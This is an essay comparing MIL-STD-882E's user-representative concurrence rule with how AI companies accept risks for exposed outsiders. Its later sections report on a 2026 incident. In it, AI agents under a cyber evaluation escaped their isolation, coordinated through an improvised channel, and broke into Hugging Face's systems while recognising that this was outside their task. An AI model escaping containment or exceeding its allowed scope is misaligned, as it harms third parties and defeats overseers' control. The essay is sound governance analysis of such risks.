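# User representative concurrence in MIL-STD-882E and the consent of people exposed to AI risk

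## What MIL-STD-882E requires before a serious or high risk is accepted

MIL-STD-882E is the United States military's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with how aircraft, vehicles, munitions and software could accidentally hurt people. Engineers remove these dangers where they can and reduce them where they cannot, but some risk nearly always remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The standard assigns this decision, known as risk acceptance, to a named official, and larger risks require a higher-ranking official. Before the official can accept a risk at either of the two highest of the four levels, Serious and High, a "user representative" must give formal agreement, or concurrence.

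The rule is relevant to artificial intelligence by analogy. An AI system's failures could hurt bystanders and members of the public who neither operate it nor chose it, and the rule seems to offer a model for protecting them because it keeps an official from accepting a risk until someone on the exposed side agrees. How well the model fits depends on who that someone is and what happens when they refuse. Summarizing the rule as "the users have to agree" is misleading on both points.

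### Hazards, risk levels and the officials who accept them

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) covers hardware and software from design through testing and use to disposal. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The event itself is a mishap. For example, a fuel line that runs too close to a hot exhaust is a hazard, and the fire that follows a leak is a mishap. Both terms concern accidents, except that they also cover environmental damage from planned events. They do not cover deaths that a weapon causes when it works as its operators intend.

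Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Severity has four categories. Catastrophic covers a mishap that could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal begins at an injury that causes the loss of a working day or at a loss of $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. Because one death is enough for Catastrophic, the highest category, a mishap that could kill one mechanic falls into the same category as one that could kill a whole town.

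Probability runs from Frequent through Probable, Occasional and Remote to Improbable. An Occasional mishap is likely to happen sometime in the life of an item. A Remote one is unlikely but possible. An Improbable one is so unlikely that assessors may assume it will not happen, which the Department generally takes to mean less than one in a million. There is also a sixth level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard there. The Department prefers real data on how often things go wrong; where none exist, assessors have to rely on the verbal descriptions. The two scales meet in a matrix:

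| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate policy, currently the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), sets who accepts each level of risk. The program manager, who runs the development of one system, accepts Low and Medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a whole military service or agency, accepts High risks. Concurrence applies to nine of the twenty combinations in the matrix, five High and four Serious.

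Suppose the fuel line from the earlier example is in a new armoured vehicle, where a fire could kill the crew. The severity is Catastrophic throughout. If engineers judge that a fire is likely sometime in the vehicle's life, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High. Only the component acquisition executive can accept it, and the user representative must first concur on the crew's behalf. If the designers then move the line further from the exhaust, so that a fire is unlikely but possible, the probability becomes Remote and the risk drops to Serious. The program executive officer can now accept it, but the user representative must still concur. If they also add an automatic shut-off valve and the estimated probability falls below one in a million, it becomes Improbable and the risk drops to Medium. The program manager can then accept it without anyone's concurrence, even though a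 fire would be as deadly as before. The same would apply to an AI hazard judged Improbable, however many people it could kill.

The probability estimate therefore determines whether the user representative must formally concur, and the program that would have to seek this concurrence also makes the estimate. Under the 2020 instruction, the lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, assesses the risks. If the engineer rates a lethal hazard Improbable, the program manager can accept the risk alone. A rating of Remote would require the agreement of two more senior people, either of whom could refuse. The user representative takes part throughout the system's life and can presumably dispute a rating, but formal concurrence applies only to the acceptance decision. A service may also approve its own tailored definitions and matrix if it derives them from the standard ones. Having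 some cut-off is practical because a general officer cannot usefully study every small hazard in a large program.

For software, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the probability of a single function failing is hard to determine and cannot be drawn from historical data. Assessors therefore combine severity with the software's degree of control over the hardware, which ranges from only giving an operator information to acting autonomously, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in safely. This combination determines how much analysis and testing the program must do. Autonomous software that could cause a death needs the most: analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the program does not complete the required work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High, and the program manager must either pay for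 the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of a High risk. Since every High acceptance needs the user representative's concurrence, a lack of evidence about software can make that concurrence necessary even when nobody has estimated a probability.

The standard sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. The Department defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The main limit on that authority's discretion is the order of work. Acceptance is the seventh of eight steps, and by then the program should have tried, in order, to design the hazard out, change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, add engineered features that interrupt it, and add warning devices. Only after these should it rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. But the duty is to reduce risk to the lowest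 acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A user representative may therefore have to consider a risk that the program could have reduced further but did not, because the fix was too expensive or would have taken too long.

Acceptance must also come before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. A hazard that nobody has found gets neither acceptance nor concurrence, but the requirement applies once someone finds it. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new standard, Gill (2012), a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, explained that an acceptance holds only for a particular configuration of the system, way of operating it and environment. One hazard may need separate acceptances for a test and for entry into service, and another if the risk later turns out to be higher than the engineers had believed.

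### Who the user representative is

The definition of "user representative" (paragraph 3.2.49 in the 2012 text) has one rule for putting a system into service, another for all other events, and a rule about rank that applies to both.

A fielding event puts a system into operational use with units in the field or fleet. For these events, the user representative is a command or agency formally designated to represent one or more users "in the capabilities and acquisition process". The designation came from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the armed forces' former process for deciding what equipment they needed. In the Air Force, the user representative is the commander of the lead command for the aircraft.

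In a non-fielding event, the role of user representative goes to whichever command or agency is in charge of the people, equipment and surroundings that the event would endanger. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force headquarters briefing on environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH), lists developmental and operational tests, field evaluations by users, and air shows as examples. A command that lends its crews to a test therefore decides whether to concur on their behalf, whether or not it will ever own the finished system.

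Whatever the event, the representative must be at a level equivalent to that of the acceptance authority. Forbes gives the examples of a general facing a general, or a general facing a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. The standard doesn't explain this rule, but the reason is fairly obvious, since a colonel would find it hard to refuse a general. The drawback is that a larger risk to a crew requires a more senior officer to speak for them, and that officer is probably further from the cockpit or the workshop.

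Forbes also wrote that the Air Force has the rule so that a system's users, by whom he meant operators and maintainers, can prevent the acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable. He said this is necessary because the users will bear the risk and the people in the acquisition chain will not. This is a good reason, and it comes close to the principle that nobody should gamble with another person's life without asking. But the rule does not give individual operators and maintainers this power. An officer of equivalent rank to the person asking for concurrence signs on behalf of their command, and the mandatory requirements in section 4 of the standard include no step at which anyone asks the individuals who will face the risk whether they accept it. The rule therefore secures a representative's agreement rather than consent, which is a person's own informed and voluntary agreement. A soldier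 under orders is in any case an awkward example of someone giving consent.

Commanders have reasons to care about the risk. They lose the crews and the aircraft if the mishap happens, and their units have to work around a dangerous design. But the fielding representative also speaks for the organisation that wants the system. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a presentation by two Pentagon engineering officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), summarised the purpose of the JCIDS manual as helping commands and services to develop capabilities quickly and cost-effectively for the warfighter. A command that has spent years in that process asking for a new aircraft will strongly want it when asked to concur. Gill noted a similar pressure later in a system's life, when grounding a fleet until engineers fix a hazard is generally unacceptable to the warfighter because of the mission.

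A user representative that stands to gain from a system and to suffer from its accidents can still judge the risk well, because it can weigh one against the other, and both matter for a combat aircraft. But when a lead command agrees to a Serious risk, its concurrence shows only that an organisation with much to gain thought the risk worth taking. It is no evidence of how someone who bears the risk and gains nothing from the system would judge it.

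According to Gill, when several services share a program, the user representative of each service has to concur in a Serious or High risk, while the lead service's acquisition executive accepts a High risk for all of them. A service that does not lead the program can therefore still hold up an acceptance, which is perhaps the closest the military rule comes to giving an outsider a say.

### What a refusal does

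Under paragraph 4.3.7, the user representative "shall provide formal concurrence before all Serious and High risk acceptance decisions". Read literally, this obliges the representative to concur, and no sentence specifies what happens if it does not. Forbes and Gill fill this gap in ways that at first seem to conflict. Forbes holds that the rule exists so that users can prevent acceptance, while Gill's slides describe formal concurrence as "a recommendation to the acceptance authority", which sounds much weaker.

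The rest of Gill's sentence reduces the conflict, because it adds that the authority "can decide against accepting the risk". When the representative is willing to take a risk and the authority is not, the representative's concurrence is indeed only advice. Gill does not claim that the authority may accept a risk after the representative has refused, and on the same slide she lists concurrence as a requirement that comes before acceptance. The two accounts are consistent if the authority needs the representative's concurrence to accept a risk but can still reject the risk after receiving it. The Air Force's 2015 policy supports this reading, since Forbes lists among its key points that the representative must agree before the acquisition executive can accept a High risk.

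Blocking an acceptance does not necessarily stop the exposure, though it is most likely to do so before a system is in service. The program may not expose anyone to the hazard until the risk is accepted, and Gill describes acceptance as part of the safety release that a program manager must issue before a test. A command that refuses to concur should therefore be able to hold up the test. The command also has practical leverage because it is responsible for the people and equipment that the test would put at risk.

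When engineers discover a High risk in an aircraft fleet already in service, crews are facing it that same day. Under Pentagon policy, the only choices are then to accept the risk immediately or ground the whole fleet. Forbes called this an impossible situation, and on 18 September 2015 the Air Force published a procedure to resolve it.

Under that procedure the program manager has 24 hours to notify the component acquisition executive and the commander of the lead command, who is the user representative. Unless either of them objects, the notice automatically puts an interim risk acceptance into effect for a period that the program manager sets, typically several days. In that time the program manager informs the units that use the aircraft, looks for quick procedural changes that might lower the probability or severity (though not enough to bring the risk below High), and sends both officials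 a fuller assessment.

Before the interim period ends, the program manager must ask for a second, longer acceptance. This allows time to find out whether changes to the equipment could remove or lower the risk, and to plan the funding and schedule for them. Before this period ends, the program manager goes back to both officials and can ask for an extension. If no further reduction is possible, the extension covers the remaining life of the system. A risk first accepted after a notice and a few days without a reply can therefore be accepted permanently, although the representative will have had to consider it more than once by then.

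The interim step lets operations continue with a High risk unless someone formally refuses it, whereas the standard requires formal acceptance first. The Air Force's reason is understandable, since it would otherwise have had to ground aircraft whenever a signature was late. The procedure notifies units in the field sooner than the standard alone guaranteed, but it gives them no part in the decision.

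The program manager may also recommend a temporary grounding to avoid the loss of life or aircraft. The acquisition executive then has 24 hours to tell the lead command and every command that uses the aircraft whether he or she supports the recommendation. If not, the executive must accept the High risk, provided that the user representative concurs first, and flying may continue. If the executive will not accept the risk or the representative does not concur, the matter passes to the commanders of the using commands. Each commander decides whether to ground that command's aircraft or to accept the High risk and keep flying.

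If a lead command refuses to concur and the acquisition executive cannot sign as a result, the aircraft can still fly the next morning. Forbes states that the program manager, the acquisition executive and the user representative all lack the authority to ground a fleet. Only an operational commander can ground aircraft, and only those under that command. He adds that operational commanders may accept operational risks without any input from acquisition. The user representative for a fielded aircraft therefore has no binding refusal, if "binding" means that the refusal stops the exposure itself.

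One advantage of this arrangement is that the acquisition chain can never compel a unit to fly an aircraft that its own commander thinks too dangerous, because operational commanders belong to the user side. If the user representative refuses and flying continues, each commander must accept the risk individually, whereas an acceptance signed at a higher level would have covered everyone. It is unclear whether this makes commanders more careful. Neither Forbes nor Gill gives an example of a user representative who refused, or who agreed only on condition that the program limit the risk, so it is hard to know how often commands use this power. It is plausible that its main effect is to lead program managers to fix a hazard before they have to take it to a general who might object, but the written procedure does not show whether this happens.

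### The public and civilian harm

Paragraph 4.3.2 of MIL-STD-882E requires the search for hazards to consider potential impacts on "personnel, infrastructure, defense systems, the public, and the environment". The severity scale doesn't distinguish between victims, so a death is Catastrophic whether it happens in the cockpit or in a house under the flight path. Danger to the public can therefore raise a risk to Serious or High, in which case the user representative must concur before the risk is accepted.

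But the user representative does not represent the public. For fielding events, it represents users. For tests and similar events, it is the command responsible for the exposed personnel, equipment and environment. "Personnel" can hardly include the public, since paragraph 4.3.2 lists the two separately. Forbes counts air shows as non-fielding events, and spectators are among the most obviously exposed groups there. A participating command might well feel responsible for the spectators and refuse to concur for that reason, but the definition does not require it to, and nobody at the event has the task of agreeing or refusing on their behalf.

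On 27 September 2023 the Department issued Change 1 to the standard, which added provisions on civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced the change to an action plan on civilian harm that the Secretary of Defense approved in August 2022. One item in the plan called for system safety reviews of future weapons to cover features that protect civilians, such as a way to render a weapon safe, a planned means of aborting it after launch, or an explosive yield that operators can adjust. Change 1 added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword and defined the term in the mandatory definitions. It also named civilian harm requirements as an example of the requirements that a program must identify, write into the system's specifications and pass down to its suppliers.

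The definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. As DeLuca and Vega quote it, it covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities", with wider effects on the services and infrastructure that civilian life depends on considered as far as practicable. It therefore applies to civilians near a target in wartime, while a family living beside a test range in peacetime still belongs to the public of paragraph 4.3.2. The design requirements now address civilians, but no one concurs on their behalf. Hales lists no change to the concurrence rule or to the definition of the user representative, and she describes the changes she doesn't list as minor ones for currency and readability.

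The 2020 instruction has one other provision that concerns people outside the military. It requires the program manager to keep a schedule of environmental analyses, under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, for the places where the service will test and field the system. The component acquisition executive or a designee approves the resulting documents. The provision requires a study of effects but no concurrence beyond the user representative's.

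### The rule from 2007 to 2026

The previous version of the standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (February 2000), already mentioned the user's view of risk. Its aim was to reduce risk to a level acceptable to the appropriate authority "as defined by the system user or customer", and that authority then accepted the remaining risk. It is not obvious from the wording how a user's definition was supposed to constrain the authority.

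On 7 March 2007 the Department changed its policy to require acceptance of a risk before any exposure to the known hazard. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the new standard's definitions, explained why this made the term "residual risk" unusable. Residual risk was the risk left after all mitigation, and an official accepted it only once, often after people had already been exposed, for instance in tests. The concept had also encouraged programs to "close" hazards and stop looking for further reductions. The 2012 revision therefore replaced the term with "event risk", the risk of one system configuration during one event. Each event risk needs its own acceptance.

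Rodriguez does not connect concurrence with the 2007 change, and the year the requirement began is uncertain, but it was in force before MIL-STD-882E appeared in May 2012. The policy text that Gill quotes includes the sentence on formal concurrence and still names MIL-STD-882D as the method to follow. The Department kept the requirement when it reissued the acquisition policy in January 2015, and again in the November 2020 instruction. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, in a copy from June 2026, lists no later change to that instruction. It does list a newer Air Force acquisition instruction, from February 2024, so details of the 2015 procedure for fielded aircraft may have changed since Forbes described it.

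A bigger change came from outside system safety when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered the Pentagon to abolish JCIDS within 120 days and return the setting of requirements to the individual services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that the order came in a memo of 20 August 2025. Another memo, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), states that the aim was to field new technology faster. According to the Defense Acquisition University, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on 15 January 2026. A briefing on the new process from MHSRS, the military health research symposium, states that each service now validates its own requirements and that the joint council of senior officers handles only matters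 that concern several services.

MIL-STD-882E defines the user representative for fielding events as a command designated "in" JCIDS, which has been abolished. The rule for tests and other non-fielding events never depended on JCIDS, nor did the rule on equal rank. The duty to obtain concurrence also survives, because it is in the 2020 instruction, which refers to the user representative "as defined in MIL-STD-882E". For older systems, the services can presumably keep using the commands they designated before. New systems are harder, because the only designation process named in the definition no longer exists. The most likely fix is for each service to name its lead command, much as the Air Force's 2015 procedure did, but it is unclear whether the new requirements process includes any formal designation of this kind. If the services do it themselves, the same organisation that states the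 requirement and buys the system will also choose who speaks for the users.

The Air Force also renamed its program executive officers Portfolio Acquisition Executives, effective 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*. The 2020 instruction has someone at "program executive officer-level" accept Serious risks, so the new executives probably take over that role without any amendment.

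A new edition of the standard, which has been under discussion for some years, could resolve these questions. In 2021 the Department set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise 882E, cancel it, or adopt a standard from outside government, which federal agencies must use where that is lawful and practical. Hales reported that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it did not require approval before people are exposed to a hazard. The group therefore evidently regards acceptance before exposure as essential. It did not include concurrence among the ten core elements it drew up for judging candidates.

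The group then turned to the shortcomings of 882E. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a second presentation from the same conference, reported that the group's technical members had found 62 gaps. A revision F would follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. The Air Force would prepare it in increments, and a revision G would come after it. In September 2025 the Department of Defense still listed the update as in progress, and in June 2026 GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still showed Change 1 as the current version. The 62 gaps were listed before JCIDS was abolished, so the missing basis for designating a fielding representative is presumably an additional gap.

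## Who is exposed to AI risk and who accepts it now

The military rule is based on the assumption that most of the people exposed to a risk belong to an organisation that can speak for them. Whether this holds for AI depends on the relationship between the people it could hurt and whoever accepts the risk. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) starts by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can hold several of these roles, and Hansson regards some combinations as ethically problematic. He then weighs risks against benefits for each individual, which can give a different result from adding them up across everyone.

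Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, applied these roles to AI, using the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's list of combinations. If one party decides and another both benefits and bears the risk, the relationship is paternalist. If the decision-maker benefits and someone else bears the risk, it is a negative externality. Douglas and his co-authors point out that this creates a moral hazard, because people who gain from a risk without bearing it have less reason to be careful. In a third combination, which they call adjudicatory, each role belongs to a different party, and the decision-maker is usually a regulator. A decision-maker can also bear a risk for someone else's benefit, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose AI-generated work turned out to infringe copyright.

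Four examples show how much the position of exposed people can vary:

| Exposed person | Who benefits | Who decides | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a military aircrew | The command and the country, and the crew in part | An acquisition official, with a user representative's concurrence for larger risks | Between paternalist and adjudicatory |
| Chatbot customer | The customer and the company | The company decides how the system works, the customer whether to use it | Paternalist, but the customer can leave |
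| Bystander whose computer an AI agent attacks | The company and its customers | The company | Negative externality |
| Person in a country without access to the model | Mostly people elsewhere | A company abroad | Negative externality |

The difference between the customer and the bystander resembles the one Douglas and colleagues draw between passengers in robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and other road users. The passengers depend on the developer for their safety, but they chose to ride and the developer is accountable to them. Other road users did not choose the risk they face from the same car, and they can keep it off their roads only by campaigning for a ban. The researchers therefore describe the developer as dominating the other road users but not the passengers. Domination here means power over someone that no effective rules or procedures constrain, and in this case only traffic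 law limits what the developer may do.

A person in a country without access to the model is in a weaker position than the road users, who can at least lobby their own government. That person's government may have no authority over the company, and the company's government doesn't depend on that person's vote. The person could still benefit indirectly, for example from a medicine that researchers found with the model's help, but that wouldn't give them a part in the decision.

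These roles depend on the risk, so the same person can be a customer in one case and a bystander in another. Someone who uses a chatbot at work has chosen the risk of bad advice, but not the risk that an AI agent from the chatbot's developer breaks into their hospital's computers. A rule that required only users' agreement would cover the first risk but not the second.

### What a trained operator has that a third party lacks

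MIL-STD-882E rates the death of a pilot and the death of someone on the ground alike, but the pilot has trained on the aircraft, knows its emergency procedures and may have an ejection seat, while the person on the ground has nothing comparable. Training and protective equipment, which the standard treats as a last resort, protect only people the program can reach. A developer cannot train someone who does not know the system exists, so it has to rely on the system's design to keep that person safe. A developer that relies mainly on user training therefore does very little to protect third parties.

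A mechanic who thinks a repair is unsafe can also tell a superior. An officer may ignore the complaint, but it can reach a commander with the power to ground the aircraft. A third party can write to an AI company, complain to a regulator or sue, but the company normally does not have to wait for an answer before it runs a test.

A member of the US armed forces who is injured in a mishap receives military medical care and may receive disability compensation. A third party usually has to find out who caused the harm and then prove it. This could be hard when an AI agent has attacked a computer over the internet, because the victim may not know that an AI was involved, let alone whose it was.

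Volunteers also join the armed forces knowing that the work is dangerous. But they don't agree to each particular hazard and cannot leave whenever they like, and conscripts did not choose to join. An aircrew's acceptance of its role is therefore much weaker than consent to a specific risk, though it is still more than a third party has given.

A third party may be better off than a soldier in some respects. No officer can order a bystander to stand near a dangerous machine, and some third parties are organisations well equipped to protect themselves. A company with a security team can detect an intrusion and shut the intruder out, whereas a household probably can't. In its ability to protect itself, such a company is more like a military command than an individual bystander.

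### Who accepts the risk under current policies

AI companies accept most of these risks under policies that they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic defines these as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It commits to publishing Risk Reports that assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits to the world justify training or deploying a model.

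Anthropic makes this judgment itself, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two cases with additional oversight. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment, which considers how much the company's model adds to the risk that other developers already create. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. To meet the "highly capable" threshold, a model would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double for reasons that plausibly include AI's own work.

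On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust further powers, allowing it to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust is probably the closest any of these companies comes to having a representative for the people exposed to AI risk. But those people do not choose the trustees and have no way to instruct them, and an external reviewer's job is to judge the quality of an argument, not to represent anyone.

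Before version 3, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment because it thought that if a careful developer paused alone while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument, and if it is right, exposed people may be better off when Anthropic continues. But the change also makes them depend more heavily on the company's own comparison of risks and benefits. The total benefit to the world can exceed the total risk even if some of the people bearing the risk receive almost nothing. Hansson's weighing of risks and benefits for each individual would show this.

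At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leadership makes the final decision on a model's safeguards. According to the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group can recommend approving a deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening the protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The people consulted are therefore mainly experts within the company.

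OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, but it requires such safeguards during development only for a Critical model. On this wording, a model that is High but not Critical could go through internal testing without these safeguards. In military terms, the requirement is stricter for fielding events than for non-fielding events, whereas MIL-STD-882E requires the risk to be accepted before either.

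OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August, after the incident described below, OpenAI was preparing another version.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, a governance body within the company had to find a model's safety case adequate before general release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a formal step for accepting systemic risk, but the developer makes that decision too. A company that signs the relevant chapter writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its model and decides whether to proceed. It must give its written framework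 to the European Commission's AI Office, but neither the Office nor anyone representing the public has to agree before the company accepts the risk.

All four arrangements have a counterpart to the military's risk acceptance authority, but none has a counterpart to the user representative, someone outside the authority's own chain whose agreement it must obtain. In this respect the military rule requires more than the AI policies do, though it is weaker than it first appears.

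### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had placed the agents in environments meant to isolate them from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, also took part. Because OpenAI was testing the models rather than serving customers with them, the test was a non-fielding event in the military sense.

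Hugging Face was the most exposed outsider. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited internal data and copied four private code repositories. Its users were also exposed, because the agents used some of their accounts and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal, and used an account with another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to store material. OpenAI found no evidence of further effects on Organization 1, and Modal confirmed that its own platform remained intact.

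The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Customers have a contract with the company and can take their business elsewhere, but the outside harm fell on organisations and people who had no part in the test. In Hansson's terms, OpenAI was the decision-maker and the main beneficiary, while others bore the risk. OpenAI could fairly reply that outsiders benefit too, because it needs such tests to learn what safeguards its models require. But that benefit is spread across everyone who might face a dangerous model, while Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion.

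It is hard to find anyone who accepted this risk beforehand. OpenAI names no official in its accounts of the test environment, the earlier warnings and the response who considered the danger to outsiders and decided to accept it. The company writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Somebody presumably made that trade-off, but choosing the settings for a test environment is different from recording a decision to allow risk to other people's computers.

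The order of events shows what OpenAI's staff knew and when outsiders learned of it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet despite restrictions | An internal OpenAI team, around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which responders trace to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
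| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal service, and rebuilds it | Incident responders, and JFrog, the software's maker, which OpenAI tells about a flaw |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI staff |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and reach outside systems | Hugging Face discovers an intrusion by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public |
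| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

### Whether the hazard was known

MIL-STD-882E requires acceptance only for known hazards, so whether its rule would have applied to the agents' escape in July depends on how one describes the hazard. The agents escaped through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. If that flaw was the hazard, nobody could have accepted it in advance and the rule would not have applied. But if the hazard was that agents under test could get past their isolation and reach the internet, an OpenAI team had already observed it by late May.

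The broader description is better for this purpose. Under the standard, a hazard is a condition, which engineers can recognise without foreseeing every detail of the accident. A fuel line beside a hot exhaust is a known hazard even if nobody can say which joint will leak. Likewise, it mattered to Hugging Face whether the agents could get out, rather than which defect let them.

OpenAI's explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is that the knowledge did not reach the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, who were unaware of the agents' improvised communication channel and the significance of what passed through it. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several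 warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had just repaired the compromised service, removed shared credentials and restricted what agents could request, so its staff may reasonably have thought that another escape was unlikely. But under the military standard the rebuilt environment would have been a new configuration, so someone would have had to accept the remaining risk before the evaluations resumed on 7 July, even if the repairs had seemed successful.

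It is less certain that the risk was large enough for this acceptance to need anyone's concurrence. The theft of private data would count towards severity mainly through its financial cost. If an escape seemed likely to happen at some point and could have cost outsiders $1 million or more, the risk would have been at least Serious, but OpenAI has published no estimate of this kind. The special rule for software could also have made the risk Serious or High. If a program has not completed the required safety work, the risk level it must record depends on how critical the software is, and only the two most critical classes count as High or Serious.

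### Whom OpenAI would have had to ask

If the military rule for tests extended to non-military equipment, the nearest equivalent of a user representative for Hugging Face's servers would be Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have needed formal agreement before 7 July from someone at Hugging Face of comparable rank to the executive accepting the risk.

OpenAI might have been able to identify Hugging Face in time. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project had used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company noticed it at the time. The other outsiders would have been much harder to predict, because an agent with internet access could attack almost any connected computer, and no single organisation is responsible for all of them. Taken literally,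 the non-fielding rule would have required either more agreements than anyone could obtain or isolation good enough to bring the risk below Serious.

A warning would have helped Hugging Face even without a right to refuse, because it could have watched for unusual activity and asked users to replace exposed credentials. Instead it discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, after an alert about its internal systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies compared findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack. This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and 55 days after OpenAI's agents had reached the internet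 in May. OpenAI told the public the following day (OpenAI, 2026).

Most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the independent account, written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that their actions were outside the scope of their task, but continued.

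This is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, because the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and the company's own investigation was outside their remit. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the earlier warnings and for the advice on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. These details are probably reliable, since they make the company look worse, but no outsider has established who decided to resume the evaluations or what that person had been told about the risk to others.

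OpenAI's new protocol for future incidents will specify who may pause an activity, who may approve restoring it and who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate". If responders cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert, the company expects them to pause the activity. This would probably have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the protocol applies once something has gone wrong, so it would give outsiders earlier notice of an incident but no part in the decision to run the test.

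## The view that those exposed must agree first

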